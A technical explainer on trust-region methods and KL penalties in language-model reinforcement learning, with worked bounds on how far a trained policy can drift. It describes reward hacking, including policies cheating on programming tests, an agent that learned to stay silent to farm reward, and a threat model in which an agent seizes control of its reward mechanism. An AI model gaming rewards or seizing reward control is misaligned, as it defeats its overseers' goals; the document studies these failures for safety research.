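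*Constrained Policy Optimization* notes that the ordinary policy-gradient step solves a similar problem, but with a limit on the Euclidean distance between parameters. Replacing that distance with the Fisher approximation makes the step follow F⁻¹ times the reward gradient instead of the reward gradient itself. The step is then longer in directions that hardly affect the outputs and shorter in directions that affect them more.

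This link holds only near the current parameters and depends on the states used to compute F. If a weight affects the outputs only in states missing from the sample, changing it appears to have no effect. For a model with a billion parameters, F would have 10¹⁸ entries, so large-scale training needs a limit that is easier to compute.

### PPO clipping

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in 2017, replaces the KL limit with a test on each sampled action. It computes the ratio r of the action's new probability to its old one and maximizes the average of

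min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c) × A),

where A is the estimated advantage and clip moves r to the nearest value in the given range. With c = 0.2, a good action contributes no further gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20%, and a bad action contributes none once its probability has fallen by more than 20%.

Clipping removes the incentive to push a probability ratio beyond the clipping range, but it doesn't keep the ratio within that range. If training and sampling use identical probabilities, every ratio is 1 at the first step on new data, so clipping has no effect and only the step size limits how far the policy changes. In later steps, the gradients of other actions can push a clipped action's ratio further out of range, because they change the same parameters.

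The ratio is also a poor measure of how much the policy has changed. Half the average of |r − 1| over the old policy's actions equals the total variation, but as Qi and colleagues point out, PPO tests a single sample of it. They compare two changes:

- A token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio is 100, so PPO clips the update, although less than 0.01 of the probability has moved.
- A token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is 0.81, so PPO allows the update, although 0.19 of the probability has moved.

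### Adding a limit on expected cost

*Constrained Policy Optimization* adds a separate safety cost, such as the time a robot spends in a forbidden area. Each update maximizes the predicted reward while keeping the predicted total cost at or below a fixed limit d and the average KL divergence from the current policy at or below δ. The algorithm predicts the cost the same way TRPO predicts the reward, using the current policy's state frequencies to weight the cost advantages.

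The prediction can be wrong, so the true expected cost may exceed the limit. The proof allows it to reach

d + √(2δ) × γM_c/(1 − γ)²,

where M_c is the largest absolute value, in any state, of the new policy's average cost advantage. For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the excess can be 1,400 × M_c. If the cost lies between 0 and 1 per step, its discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if M_c is below about 0.07. A matching result allows the reward to fall by 1,400 times the corresponding reward advantage in one update.

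The paper also derives an update that would satisfy the limit exactly, but its steps would probably be too small for practical use. In the paper's experiments on simulated robots, the practical version raised the reward while enforcing the constraints.

Since the limit d stays fixed while the trust region moves, the allowed excess does not add up over many updates. However, after a large violation, the next trust region may contain no policy that meets the limit.

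### Reward and acceptability, one step and many

Without a cost limit, the improvement bound applies only to the measured reward. Suppose "aa" is a harmful reply in the two-token example. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.35 provably improves the reward, but it also triples the probability of "aa", from 4% to 12%. Because "aa" earns the same reward as the harmless "bb", the bound doesn't reflect this harm. A policy can likewise satisfy the bound at every update while it learns to exploit a flaw in the reward.

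A second confusion is between a single update and the whole of training. If no update lowers the reward, the final reward is at least as high as the first. But even if each policy is close to the previous one, the final policy can be far from the first, because small changes can add up.

For two Gaussian policies with unit variance, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between their means. An update of 0.01 nats therefore moves the mean by √0.02, or about 0.14. After 100 such updates in the same direction, the mean has moved by about 14.1, and the divergence from the starting policy is about 14.1²/2, or 100 nats. The per-step limits add up to 1 nat, which is the expected divergence only if each update goes in an independent random direction. A typical action of the new policy is now about 14 standard deviations from the original mean, so the original policy would practically never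 take it.

TRPO, PPO and the newer methods below do not limit this drift, which a penalty toward a fixed reference policy addresses directly.

### Replies of thousands of tokens

The penalty 2T(T − 1)α² grows with the square of the reply's length, T. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, calculate it for replies of 4,096 tokens and a maximum KL divergence of 0.0001 nats per token. Using Pinsker's inequality, which says that squared total variation is at most half the KL divergence, they get a penalty of 4,096 × 4,095 × 0.0001 ≈ 1,677. The bound is useless at this length because the reward is at most 1. With the same divergence per token, the penalty is below 1 only for replies of up to 100 tokens.

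The classical argument assumes that the chance of having reached a different context (the prompt plus the tokens so far) grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Li and colleagues tighten this step in several ways. For the last column of the table, they also assume a total variation of at most 0.005 per token.

| Bound | Limit on the change in context | KL limits only | KL and total variation limits |
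|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Grows with the number of tokens | 1,677 | 839 |
| Capped | The same, but never above 1 | 113.8 | 79.9 |
| Square-root | Grows with the square root of the number of tokens | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Mixed | Uses a known limit for the whole reply | 8.2 | 4.1 |

The mixed bounds also assume that the KL divergence over the whole reply is at most 0.01 nats and, for the last column, that the total variation over the whole reply is at most 0.05. With only the per-token limits, the best values are 35.0 and 24.7.

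These numbers do not support Li and colleagues' description of their results as the first "non-vacuous" improvement guarantees for long replies. A total variation of 0.05 over the whole reply means that the expected reward cannot change by more than 0.05. To certify an improvement with the bound of 4.1, the gain predicted by the surrogate would have to exceed 4.1, which is more than 80 times the largest possible gain. Li and colleagues also derive an adaptive bound that can be lower when the changes are concentrated in a few positions, but the table gives only its worst case, which is no better than the square-root bound.

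Qi and colleagues avoid the squared length in the penalty by using an average. They sum the total variation over a reply's tokens, then average that sum over replies. For a reward of at most 1, the penalty is four times this average, but the surrogate's predicted gain is at most twice the average. The guaranteed improvement is therefore never positive.

### Why an average does not limit the maximum

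Every bound in the table depends on the largest divergence in any context the policy can reach. Li and colleagues prove that no limit on the average divergence can control this maximum. In their example, the divergence is 1 nat in a context that occurs with probability q and zero everywhere else. The average is then q nats, which can be arbitrarily small, while the maximum remains 1 nat.

In a safety setting, the rare context could be a dangerous request that makes up one in 10,000 prompts. Suppose an update lowers the model's refusal rate on that request from 99% to 1%. If we treat refusal as a single yes-or-no action, the divergence on that prompt is 4.5 nats, but the average over all prompts is 0.00045 nats. A limit of 0.001 nats on the average divergence would allow this update. A check on the maximum divergence would detect it only if the request appeared in the training sample.

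### Four newer limits for language models

Training a language model this way usually involves one program that generates the replies and another that computes the gradients. Even with identical weights, the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their components for each token, a tiny rounding difference can change which components are used. Li and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other. A policy can therefore be outside its trust region before training has changed any weights.

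| Method | What it checks | What it does beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO clipping | Ratio of the sampled token's probabilities | Drops the token's gradient if it would increase the change |
| Trust region masking | Largest or average KL divergence in a reply | Discards the whole reply |
| DPPO | Change in the sampled token's probability, or an estimate from the likeliest tokens | Drops the token's gradient if it would increase the change |
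| TROLL | KL divergence over the likeliest tokens | Trains on the nearest distribution within the limit |
| DRPO | Change in the sampled token's probability | Reverses the token's gradient if it would increase the change |

In trust region masking, the version of Li and colleagues' method that checks the maximum divergence learns from a reply only if every token's divergence is within the limit. This does not supply the missing guarantee. The theorem requires the limit to hold in every reachable context, and if it did, masking would remove nothing. A single rejected reply shows that the requirement fails, yet the researchers recommend monitoring for an acceptance rate of only above 70%. They also derive a guarantee without this requirement, but it subtracts the rejection rate from the certified gain, so rejecting 30% of replies would lower that gain by 0.3 when the maximum reward is 1.

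Masking also favours short replies. If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of exceeding the limit, 95% of 500-token replies pass but only 66% of 4,096-token replies do.

In tests with an 8-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, masking kept training stable, while PPO clipping widened the mismatch between the two programs and lowered the score. The limit was 0.05 nats per token, 500 times the value in the table of bounds. The square-root formula gives an error bound of about 2,600 at that limit without further assumptions about the whole reply, so the experiment is evidence that masking keeps training stable but not evidence for the theorem.

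Divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), from Qi and colleagues, keeps PPO's basic design but measures the change in a token's probability instead of the ratio of new to old probability. With a limit of 0.15, it allows a rare token to rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 but blocks further decreases for a common token that has dropped from 0.99 to 0.80. The simplest version uses only the sampled token, so it can underestimate the total variation, but tracking the 20 most likely tokens gave similar results.

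Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems it was known to be able to solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. DPPO nearly reached 100%, while methods without a trust region collapsed. Training also collapsed when the researchers measured change relative to probabilities recomputed by the training program instead of the probabilities used to generate the replies.

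The damage came from at most 0.5% of updates. Each involved a token from a poorly rated reply, and the token's probability had already fallen by more than 0.5. Blocking only these updates stabilized an otherwise unconstrained method, but blocking only those where the probability had fallen by more than 0.8 did not.

In larger tests, DPPO learned faster and more stably than GRPO, a common PPO variant that compares each reply's reward with the average for several replies to the same prompt. It also raised a learned preference reward faster, but this is useful only to the extent that the reward reflects what people want.

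*TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) projects each token's new distribution onto the set of distributions within a KL limit of the old one. The result is a weighted geometric average of the two, rescaled to sum to 1. If the old probabilities are 50/50, the new ones are 90/10 and the limit is 0.1 nats, the projection gives about 72/28. Gradients pass through the projection, so a token beyond the limit still contributes to learning.

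The projected distribution exists only during training. The model's own output can still be 90/10, and an added penalty pulls it toward 72/28 without forcing it there. TROLL therefore places a hard constraint on the probabilities in the training objective but only a soft one on the model that people use.

Becker and colleagues compared TROLL with clipping for two models, five training algorithms and three sets of mathematics problems. TROLL had the higher success rate in 28 of the 30 comparisons. With GRPO and the 8-billion-parameter model, it raised success on held-out problems from 64.0% to 69.1%. With GSPO, TROLL ended at 70.6% and clipping at 0%, because training collapsed under clipping.

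**DRPO.** A method from June 2026, divergence regularized policy optimization, replaces DPPO's abrupt cut-off with a gradual one. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, multiply a token's gradient by

1 − (change in probability)/δ

when the update would increase the change, and by 1 plus the same fraction when it would reduce it. The first factor reaches zero at the limit δ and is negative beyond it, which pushes the policy back.

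Across six settings with different models and numerical precisions, DRPO matched or exceeded the best accuracy of the other methods, which included GRPO and DPPO but not TROLL or masking. Its lead over DPPO depends partly on tuning, because in one low-precision setting DPPO did about as well with a limit of 0.6 instead of 0.15. Training without a trust region sometimes worked well, but accuracy dropped during training in three of the six settings, in one case from 25% to 17%.

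Yao and colleagues attribute most of DRPO's gain to the reversed gradient, but the value they report, δ = 12.5, is inconsistent with this explanation. A probability cannot change by more than 1, so by their formula the factor would always lie between 0.92 and 1.08 and the gradient would never reverse. DRPO would then be nearly identical to the method without a trust region, which was much less stable. Perhaps the reported number is scaled differently from the δ in the formula. If 12.5 were 1/δ, for example, the limit would be 0.08.

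## What a KL penalty to a reference policy guarantees

Unlike a trust region, the KL penalty in RLHF can limit the policy's total drift, because its reference policy stays fixed. How well it protects against a particular behaviour depends on how likely that behaviour is under the reference policy and how much reward the behaviour earns.

### The policy that the penalty favours

For a single prompt, the objective is

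J(π) = E_π[r] − β × KL(π, π₀),

where E_π[r] is the expected reward of the policy π, and π₀ is the reference policy. If a model could represent any probabilities at all, the best policy would give each reply y the probability

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting that into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

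J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*).

Only the last term depends on π. It is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimum.

Suppose the reference policy chooses between two replies with equal probability, and one earns 0.22 more reward. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy makes the better reply exp(2.2), or about 9, times as likely as the other, a 90/10 split. With β = 1, the factor is 1.25 and the split is about 55/45.

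The normalising constant Z cancels when one reply's probability is divided by another's. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) draw two conclusions from this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. First, small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. At β = 0.001, an extra 0.01 of reward multiplies a reply's probability relative to another's by about 22,000. Second, replies with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference policy, whatever β is. If a reference policy cheats on a programming test ten times as often as it solves the problem, and both earn full reward, the optimal policy does too.

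*ARMOR* (2026), which introduces a method for stabilizing language model training, describes a related weakness. Because the new policy is the first argument of the KL divergence, the penalty hardly discourages dropping outputs that the reference policy often produces. A policy can therefore collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty if the reference policy already uses them. If the shortcuts have a total reference probability of 5%, a policy that uses only them can have a KL divergence as low as ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats.

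### Reading the penalty as Bayesian inference

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood of some evidence, and π* is the posterior. In the paper's example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, π* is the reference policy's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

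A smaller β gives the evidence more weight. With β = 0.1, the likelihood is the original probability raised to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges had all found the text inoffensive. If the judgments all come from one flawed reward model, they are not independent, and the posterior is far too confident.

Korbak and colleagues use this reading to distinguish choosing a wrong target π* from failing to reach the target in training. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of the second failure, using very simple language models and β = 0.02. After training, 99.6% of outputs were valid on average, but the total variation from the ideal distribution was 0.70. Another policy of the same type had a total variation of 0.36.

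A guarantee that assumes perfect optimization may not apply to a real model. The bound below avoids this problem because it requires only the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy.

### How likely a rare event can become

Let q be the probability of some event under the reference policy, for example that a reply contains a dangerous instruction, and let p be its probability under the trained policy. The KL divergence between the two policies is exactly the sum of

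- p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),
- p times the KL divergence among replies in which the event occurs, and
- (1 − p) times the KL divergence among the other replies.

A KL divergence is never negative, so the expression in p and q cannot exceed the total. This is a case of the data-processing inequality: describing outcomes more coarsely, here by recording only whether the event occurred, cannot increase the KL divergence. If the total is at most K nats, then

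p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ K.

The table shows the largest p that satisfies this inequality.

| Probability under the reference policy | Budget of 0.1 nats | Budget of 1 nat | Budget of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 3.7% | 22% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 52% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.5% | 4.3% | 39% |

A policy can reach the values in the table by multiplying the probability of every reply in the event by the same factor and scaling down the rest, so no argument based on KL divergence alone can give a tighter upper bound on the risk.

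The limit falls slowly as the event becomes rarer, because q enters only through its logarithm. A simpler, slightly looser version is

p ≤ (K + 0.69) / ln(1/q).

A KL budget of 1 nat guarantees that an event's probability stays below 1% only if the reference policy gives the event a probability below about 10⁻⁴⁶. With a budget of 10 nats, that threshold falls to about 10⁻⁴³⁷. A particular 50-token text can easily have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁶, but a kind of behaviour usually includes a vast number of texts, whose probabilities add up.

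A KL budget bounds the probability of any event that is rare enough, relative to that budget, under the reference policy. But a budget of several nats gives little protection against most events that people would call rare.

### A penalty sets a price, not a budget

The RLHF objective does not set K. As a soft constraint, it only charges β for each nat. Suppose an event with a reference probability of one in a million earns 1 more reward than everything else. The optimum multiplies its odds by exp(1/β):

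- With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the event's probability rises to about 2%.
- With β = 0.05, the factor is about 485 million, and the probability rises to 99.8%.

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the KL divergence at the optimum from 0.19 to 13.8 nats. The event's probability reaches 50% at β ≈ 0.072, so a developer who tests at 0.1 might see little sign of what happens at 0.05.

A limited range of rewards implies a limit on KL divergence. If the highest and lowest possible rewards differ by R, no policy can gain more than R over the reference policy. Any policy that does at least as well as the reference on the penalized objective therefore has a KL divergence from it of at most R/β, where β is the penalty coefficient. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 10 nats. A learned reward without an upper limit gives no such guarantee, which matters most when its errors are heavy-tailed,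 meaning that very large errors are not extremely rare.

All these budgets apply to a whole reply or, for an agent, a whole series of actions. Per-token divergences add up, so an average of 0.01 nats per token is 10 nats over 1,000 tokens.

### When the reference policy predicts trusted people

The bound protects only against events that are rare under the reference policy. For a language model, this policy usually comes from training on human text. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if the reference policy is an excellent predictor of people who would never take the unwanted action.

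Training a predictor on people's actions makes KL(people, predictor) small, and the penalty keeps KL(policy, predictor) small. But KL(policy, people) can still be large because KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance between two points is never more than the sum of their distances to a third.

For example, suppose people never take some action and the predictor gives it a probability of one in a million. KL(people, predictor) is then about a millionth of a nat, so by this measure the predictor is almost perfect. A policy allowed a KL divergence of up to 10 nats from the predictor can still take the action 76% of the time. Such a policy's KL divergence from the people is infinite, because they never take the action.

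Cohen and colleagues argue that this gap is likely to matter for capable agents. Their argument has five premises:

1. The reward is imperfect, and policies that earn nearly the maximum are unacceptable.
2. In a new situation, a careful predictor leaves some probability on actions that the people would never take, because its data do not rule them out.
3. It leaves more probability on simple behaviours than on complicated ones.
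4. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple, because a short program can define them: search for the actions with the highest reward and take them.
5. An optimizer can find these behaviours and make them much more likely.

The premise about unacceptable policies depends on the setting more than the others do. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that acts in the real world and could permanently secure the maximum reward by taking control of the mechanism that issues it. For a program that only sorts numbers, the highest-scoring policy may be what the designers want.

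### The theorem on new situations

Their first theorem makes the argument precise for Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction. The predictor considers every computable explanation of the data and gives each a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus the length, in bits, of its program. The proof has four steps:

1. Choose an event that has not happened yet, such as a particular date. For every program in the mixture, there is a modified program that behaves identically until the event and then follows a policy with nearly maximal reward.
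2. The modification adds a fixed number of bits, Δ, to describe the event, the reward and the target level of reward, plus some code for the search. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.
3. Until the event happens, both programs predict the same actions, so no amount of data can favour one over the other.
4. When the event happens, the modified programs together still hold at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the total weight. The predictor thus gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-reward policy gives it.

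The KL divergence of the high-reward policy from the predictor is therefore at most Δ × ln 2 nats, no matter how long the policy then runs. This bound holds even if the people in the training data are perfectly safe.

More data helps very little. It helps only because, as simple events occur, the simplest event that has not yet occurred takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent can also save its budget by imitating the predictor until a suitable event occurs.

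The size of Δ limits what the theorem implies for practical budgets. Ten nats are 14.4 bits, less than two bytes of program. If the extra code took 1,000 bytes, the bound would be about 5,500 nats. The theorem would then show that a budget of 5,500 nats is too large, but not whether 10 nats is safe. Cohen and colleagues call the constant for the search code small, though its value depends on the programming language used to measure program length.

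A per-token limit weakens this objection for long-running agents. At 0.01 nats per token, an agent accumulates 5,500 nats of divergence over 550,000 tokens, while Δ stays the same. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers think in terms of total divergence.

### Real predictors are not ideal Bayesians

Cohen and colleagues accept that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic, since no computer can run it exactly, but they regard it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. They argue that if such reasoning causes a problem, developers should expect the problem to appear as real predictors become more careful.

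In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to copy demonstrations of simulated robot tasks. The networks' predicted variance fell almost to zero in states far from the demonstrations, where they should have been least certain.

An overconfident reference policy makes the KL penalty too strong. For two Gaussian policies whose means differ by 1, the divergence is 0.5 nats if both standard deviations are 1, but 50 nats if both are 0.1. The penalty then keeps the new policy close to the reference policy's mean action, even where that action is poor. Rudner and colleagues found that this made training slow and unstable.

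Their result contradicts the premise that predictors stay uncertain in new situations, at least for this kind of network. The result doesn't make the penalty safe, because a confident guess can also be harmful. Rudner and colleagues improved learning by using a reference policy whose uncertainty grows with distance from the demonstrations, the property that Cohen and colleagues' argument requires.

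### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also tested the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that had learned only to predict text. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified model wrote the student's. A separate model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this score as its reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

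The agent was a small trained layer that adjusted Mixtral's token probabilities. A constant penalty per token had not worked because either the agent found a rewarding strategy and the penalty became negligible, or the penalty was so high that the agent learned nothing. The sharp switch between β = 0.1 and β = 0.05 in the example above suggests why such a penalty is hard to tune. The researchers instead built a hard limit into the agent, capping total KL at 10 or 20 nats per episode.

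With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5 each time. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies, because once both sides had been silent for a while, Mixtral itself predicted more silence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into the episode. With 10 nats, it used nearly all its budget to move towards silence but could not fully enforce it.

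The researchers had another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compare the teacher's behaviour in pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Mixtral against the 10-nat agents | Mixtral in 84.7% of pairs | Mixtral in 71.0% |
| Unmodified Mixtral against the 20-nat agents | Mixtral in 88.7% | Mixtral in 96.0% |
| 10-nat against 20-nat agents | 10-nat agents in 82.3% | 10-nat agents in 85.7% |

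Doubling the episode length without raising the KL budget halved the average divergence per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. An agent can diverge sharply when it enters an unusual pattern and then add almost no divergence by staying in it, so a low average per token can hide a complete change in behaviour.

The experiment is good evidence that an optimizer can amplify a simple behaviour within a small KL budget, but weaker evidence that the people whose text Mixtral learned from almost never behaved this way. Cohen and colleagues note that e¹⁰ is about 22,000 and doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind has a teacher who keeps saying nothing. But that figure applies only if the agent is always silent. If it were silent in half of its episodes, a KL of 10 nats would imply only that Mixtral gives silence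 a probability of at least one in two billion.

The experiment also does not test the premise that high-reward policies are simple because a short program can search for them. Silence is simple in itself, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, and it happened to score well. Mixtral also learned from text in general, not from a selected group of trusted teachers, so its tendency to continue a silence may reflect that text rather than caution about an unfamiliar situation.

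### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary predictor with a pessimistic one, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda introduced in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). This predictor keeps every explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour that remains sufficiently plausible, and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of these explanations gives it. These probabilities may sum to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

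Suppose two explanations remain. One gives "continue" a probability of 1 and "delete the files" a probability of 0. The other gives "continue" 0.7 and "delete the files" 0.3. The pessimistic imitator continues with probability 0.7, asks for help with probability 0.3, and never deletes the files. An ordinary Bayesian predictor that weighted the explanations equally would give deletion a probability of 0.15, which an optimizer could amplify.

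If the true explanation is among those that the imitator keeps, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Lowering a reference probability can only increase the KL divergence, so a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator, even though KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Events that are only moderately rare under the demonstrator can still become likely under the policy, as the table of bounds shows.

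The true explanation stays in the set with high probability if the imitator gave it some prior weight and the threshold for keeping explanations is low enough. A low threshold also keeps more wrong explanations, so the imitator asks for help more often. These requests still become rare over time, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite.

Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for realistic problems, which is the main obstacle. Cohen and colleagues consider approximating the set of explanations with an ensemble of models, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because every model in the ensemble might miss the true explanation.

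Readers on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, raised a different objection to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. One argued that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another, replying to a defence of imitation, said that people can often judge results they could not produce themselves. For example, someone can reward a cure for malaria without recognizing the steps that lead to it. Cohen and colleagues concede part of this and say their method aims for performance somewhat above human level without catastrophe.

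A further comment compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples in image recognition, where small changes to a picture cause a classifier to mislabel it. It suggested that replies should look normal both token by token and in summary. The data-processing inequality already ensures that summaries diverge from the reference policy no more than the full text does. But if the reference policy mispredicts what people would write, checking summaries against it does not correct the error.

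### Total variation and caps on the probability ratio

Limits on other measures of departure from the reference policy give different guarantees. A limit on total variation restricts how many percentage points any event's probability can rise. A cap of c on the probability ratio prevents any reply from becoming more than c times as likely as under the reference policy. The same bound holds for any event, because an event's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its replies. The cap also keeps the KL divergence at or below ln c, so a cap of e (about 2.72) is stricter than a KL limit of 1 nat.

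| Probability under the reference policy | Total variation at most 0.1 | KL divergence at most 1 nat | Probability ratio at most 2.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 9.5% | 0.0003% |
| 1% | 11% | 36% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, an optimizer raises the probability only of actions that maximize the expected reward. Moving 1% of the probability uses the same amount of the limit whichever action receives it, so the optimizer gives it all to the action with the highest expected reward, even if a perfectly trustworthy reference policy would never take that action. Constraining KL divergence instead prevents this, because any action with a reference probability of 0 must stay at 0.

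One paper concludes that total variation is a much worse regularizer than KL divergence, but this depends on how tight the limit is. Limiting total variation to 0.001 keeps the probability of every event within 0.1 percentage points of its value under the reference policy. It also prevents the probability of any useful behaviour from rising by more than 0.1 percentage points.

For rare events, the cap on the ratio is by far the strongest of these limits. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) base their method in *Conformal Policy Control* on this cap. They train a new policy freely, cap the probability of each output at b times its value under a known safe policy, and then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1.

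Suppose the safe policy gives three outputs probabilities of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%, and training changes these to 20%, 30% and 50%. Capping each at b = 2 times its probability under the safe policy gives 20%, 19.8% and 0.2%. These sum to 40%, so rescaling gives 50%, 49.5% and 0.5%. The third output is now five times as likely as under the safe policy, not twice, because rescaling divides by 0.4. Without the cap, it would be 500 times as likely.

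The method chooses b from data rather than relying on the developer's judgment. Each past output of the safe policy comes with a record of whether it violated the constraint. The method estimates the new policy's risk by weighting each record by how much more or less likely the output is under the new policy than under the safe one. It starts with a small b and raises it until a conservative version of this estimate would exceed the permitted risk. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected risk then stays near the permitted level, with an error that depends on how much one record can change the choice of b.

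In a test that imitated the design of biological molecules, a small language model proposed sequences that were checked against a feasibility rule. Without the cap, more than 80% of the proposals soon broke the rule. With the cap, the violation rate followed the level the researchers had chosen. Moderate limits also slightly improved the best results, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

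The guarantee holds on average over situations, and it assumes that the kinds of situation stay the same. It also requires enough data for the risk being certified, because the algorithm counts one extra, unseen case as a violation. Even with equal weights and no recorded violations, certifying a risk of one in a million takes about a million records.

If no single policy is known to be safe, several models can be used instead. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability each model assigns to it. It accepts the output with probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. After R rejections, it gives no answer.

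For every set of unsafe outputs, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If these models produce a hidden flaw in one program in a million, then with R = 10 the algorithm does so in at most one in 100,000, even if another model inserts the flaw every time. Like the pessimistic imitator, the algorithm relies on low probabilities and abstains when the models disagree. Kalai and colleagues warn that the output distributions of even harmless language models may overlap very little. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.01, ten attempts end without an answer about 90% of the time.

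A cap must also apply to the whole output. If each token may become 10% more likely, a text of 100 tokens can become about 14,000 times as likely (1.1¹⁰⁰).

The main drawback of capping the ratio of the trained policy's probabilities to the reference policy's is that the cap limits rare successes by the same factor as rare harms. If the reference policy solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, a cap of 10 limits the trained policy to a success rate of 1%, whereas a KL budget of 7 nats would allow it to succeed every time.

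## KL penalties and reward hacking in language models

Developers adopted the KL penalty mainly to limit reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the measured reward in ways its designers did not want. A learned reward is most accurate on text similar to its training data, much of which usually comes from the reference policy. The closer the trained policy stays to the reference, therefore, the better the learned reward should match what people want.

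### How the penalty entered training from human feedback

*Sequence Tutor* (2016) started from a sequence model trained on existing data and trained a new one to earn rewards while keeping its KL divergence from the original small. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. People chose the best of four texts, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the policy then trained on the modified reward

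r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The average of this quantity over the policy's own texts y is the penalized objective from the previous section. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep the outputs varied and keep the policy in the range where the reward model was valid. In some tasks the penalty was also part of the goal, because people judged only the style of a text, such as how positive it was, and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

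Runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so in some experiments Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training, by at most 2% per update, to steer the divergence towards a target. This approximately constrains the total divergence, whereas a fixed β sets only the penalty per nat.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) kept the KL penalty, partly to stop the policy from producing outputs too different from those the reward model saw in training.

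Staying close to the reference model does not help if the human judgments are flawed. Ziegler and colleagues' summarization models learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred these summaries even to ones written by people, possibly because copying is an easy way to be accurate and some labellers used copying as a quick check for accuracy.

### Gold and proxy reward models

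Overoptimization is training that raises the measured reward so far that the true objective gets worse. Human judgments are too expensive for measuring this in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model defined the true reward and labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

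They used two optimization methods, reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling draws n replies from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the initial policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the fitted curves are

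- d(a − bd) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. According to these formulas, best-of-n sampling loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence of the peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 10 nats.

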